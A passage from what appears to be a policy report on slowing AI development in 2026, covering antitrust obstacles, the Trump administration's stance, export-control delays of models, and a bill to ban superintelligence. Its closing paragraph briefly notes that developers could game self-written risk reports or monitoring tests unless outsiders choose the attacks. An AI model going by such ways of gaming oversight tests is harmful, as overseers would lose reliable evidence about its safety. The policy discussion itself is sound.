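Developers can take some steps without their rivals' agreement, as Microsoft did when it published its score and Anthropic did when it delayed its training. Altman suggests discussing perplexity under the White House Accord, in which the companies promised to establish safety standards, but a voluntary accord probably can't protect them from a competition lawsuit. A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would solve this problem, because the companies would no longer be agreeing with each other, and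 it would also bind developers that refuse to limit themselves.

President Trump has shown no interest in such a law. Alberto reports that Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Trump also said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

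His government has nevertheless slowed AI companies when it saw a threat to national security. Before the employees published their letter, Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials' concerns had forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reported. Those measures restricted who could use finished models, not training, but they suggest that officials might accept a limit they saw as a security measure, especially after another serious break-in.

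Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, and Casar argues that slowing down isn't enough. thezvi supports compulsory risk assessments and audits, but doesn't see how a law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. A monitoring milestone has the same weakness if the developer writes the test, but is much harder to game if outsiders choose the attacks and count how many the developer stops.
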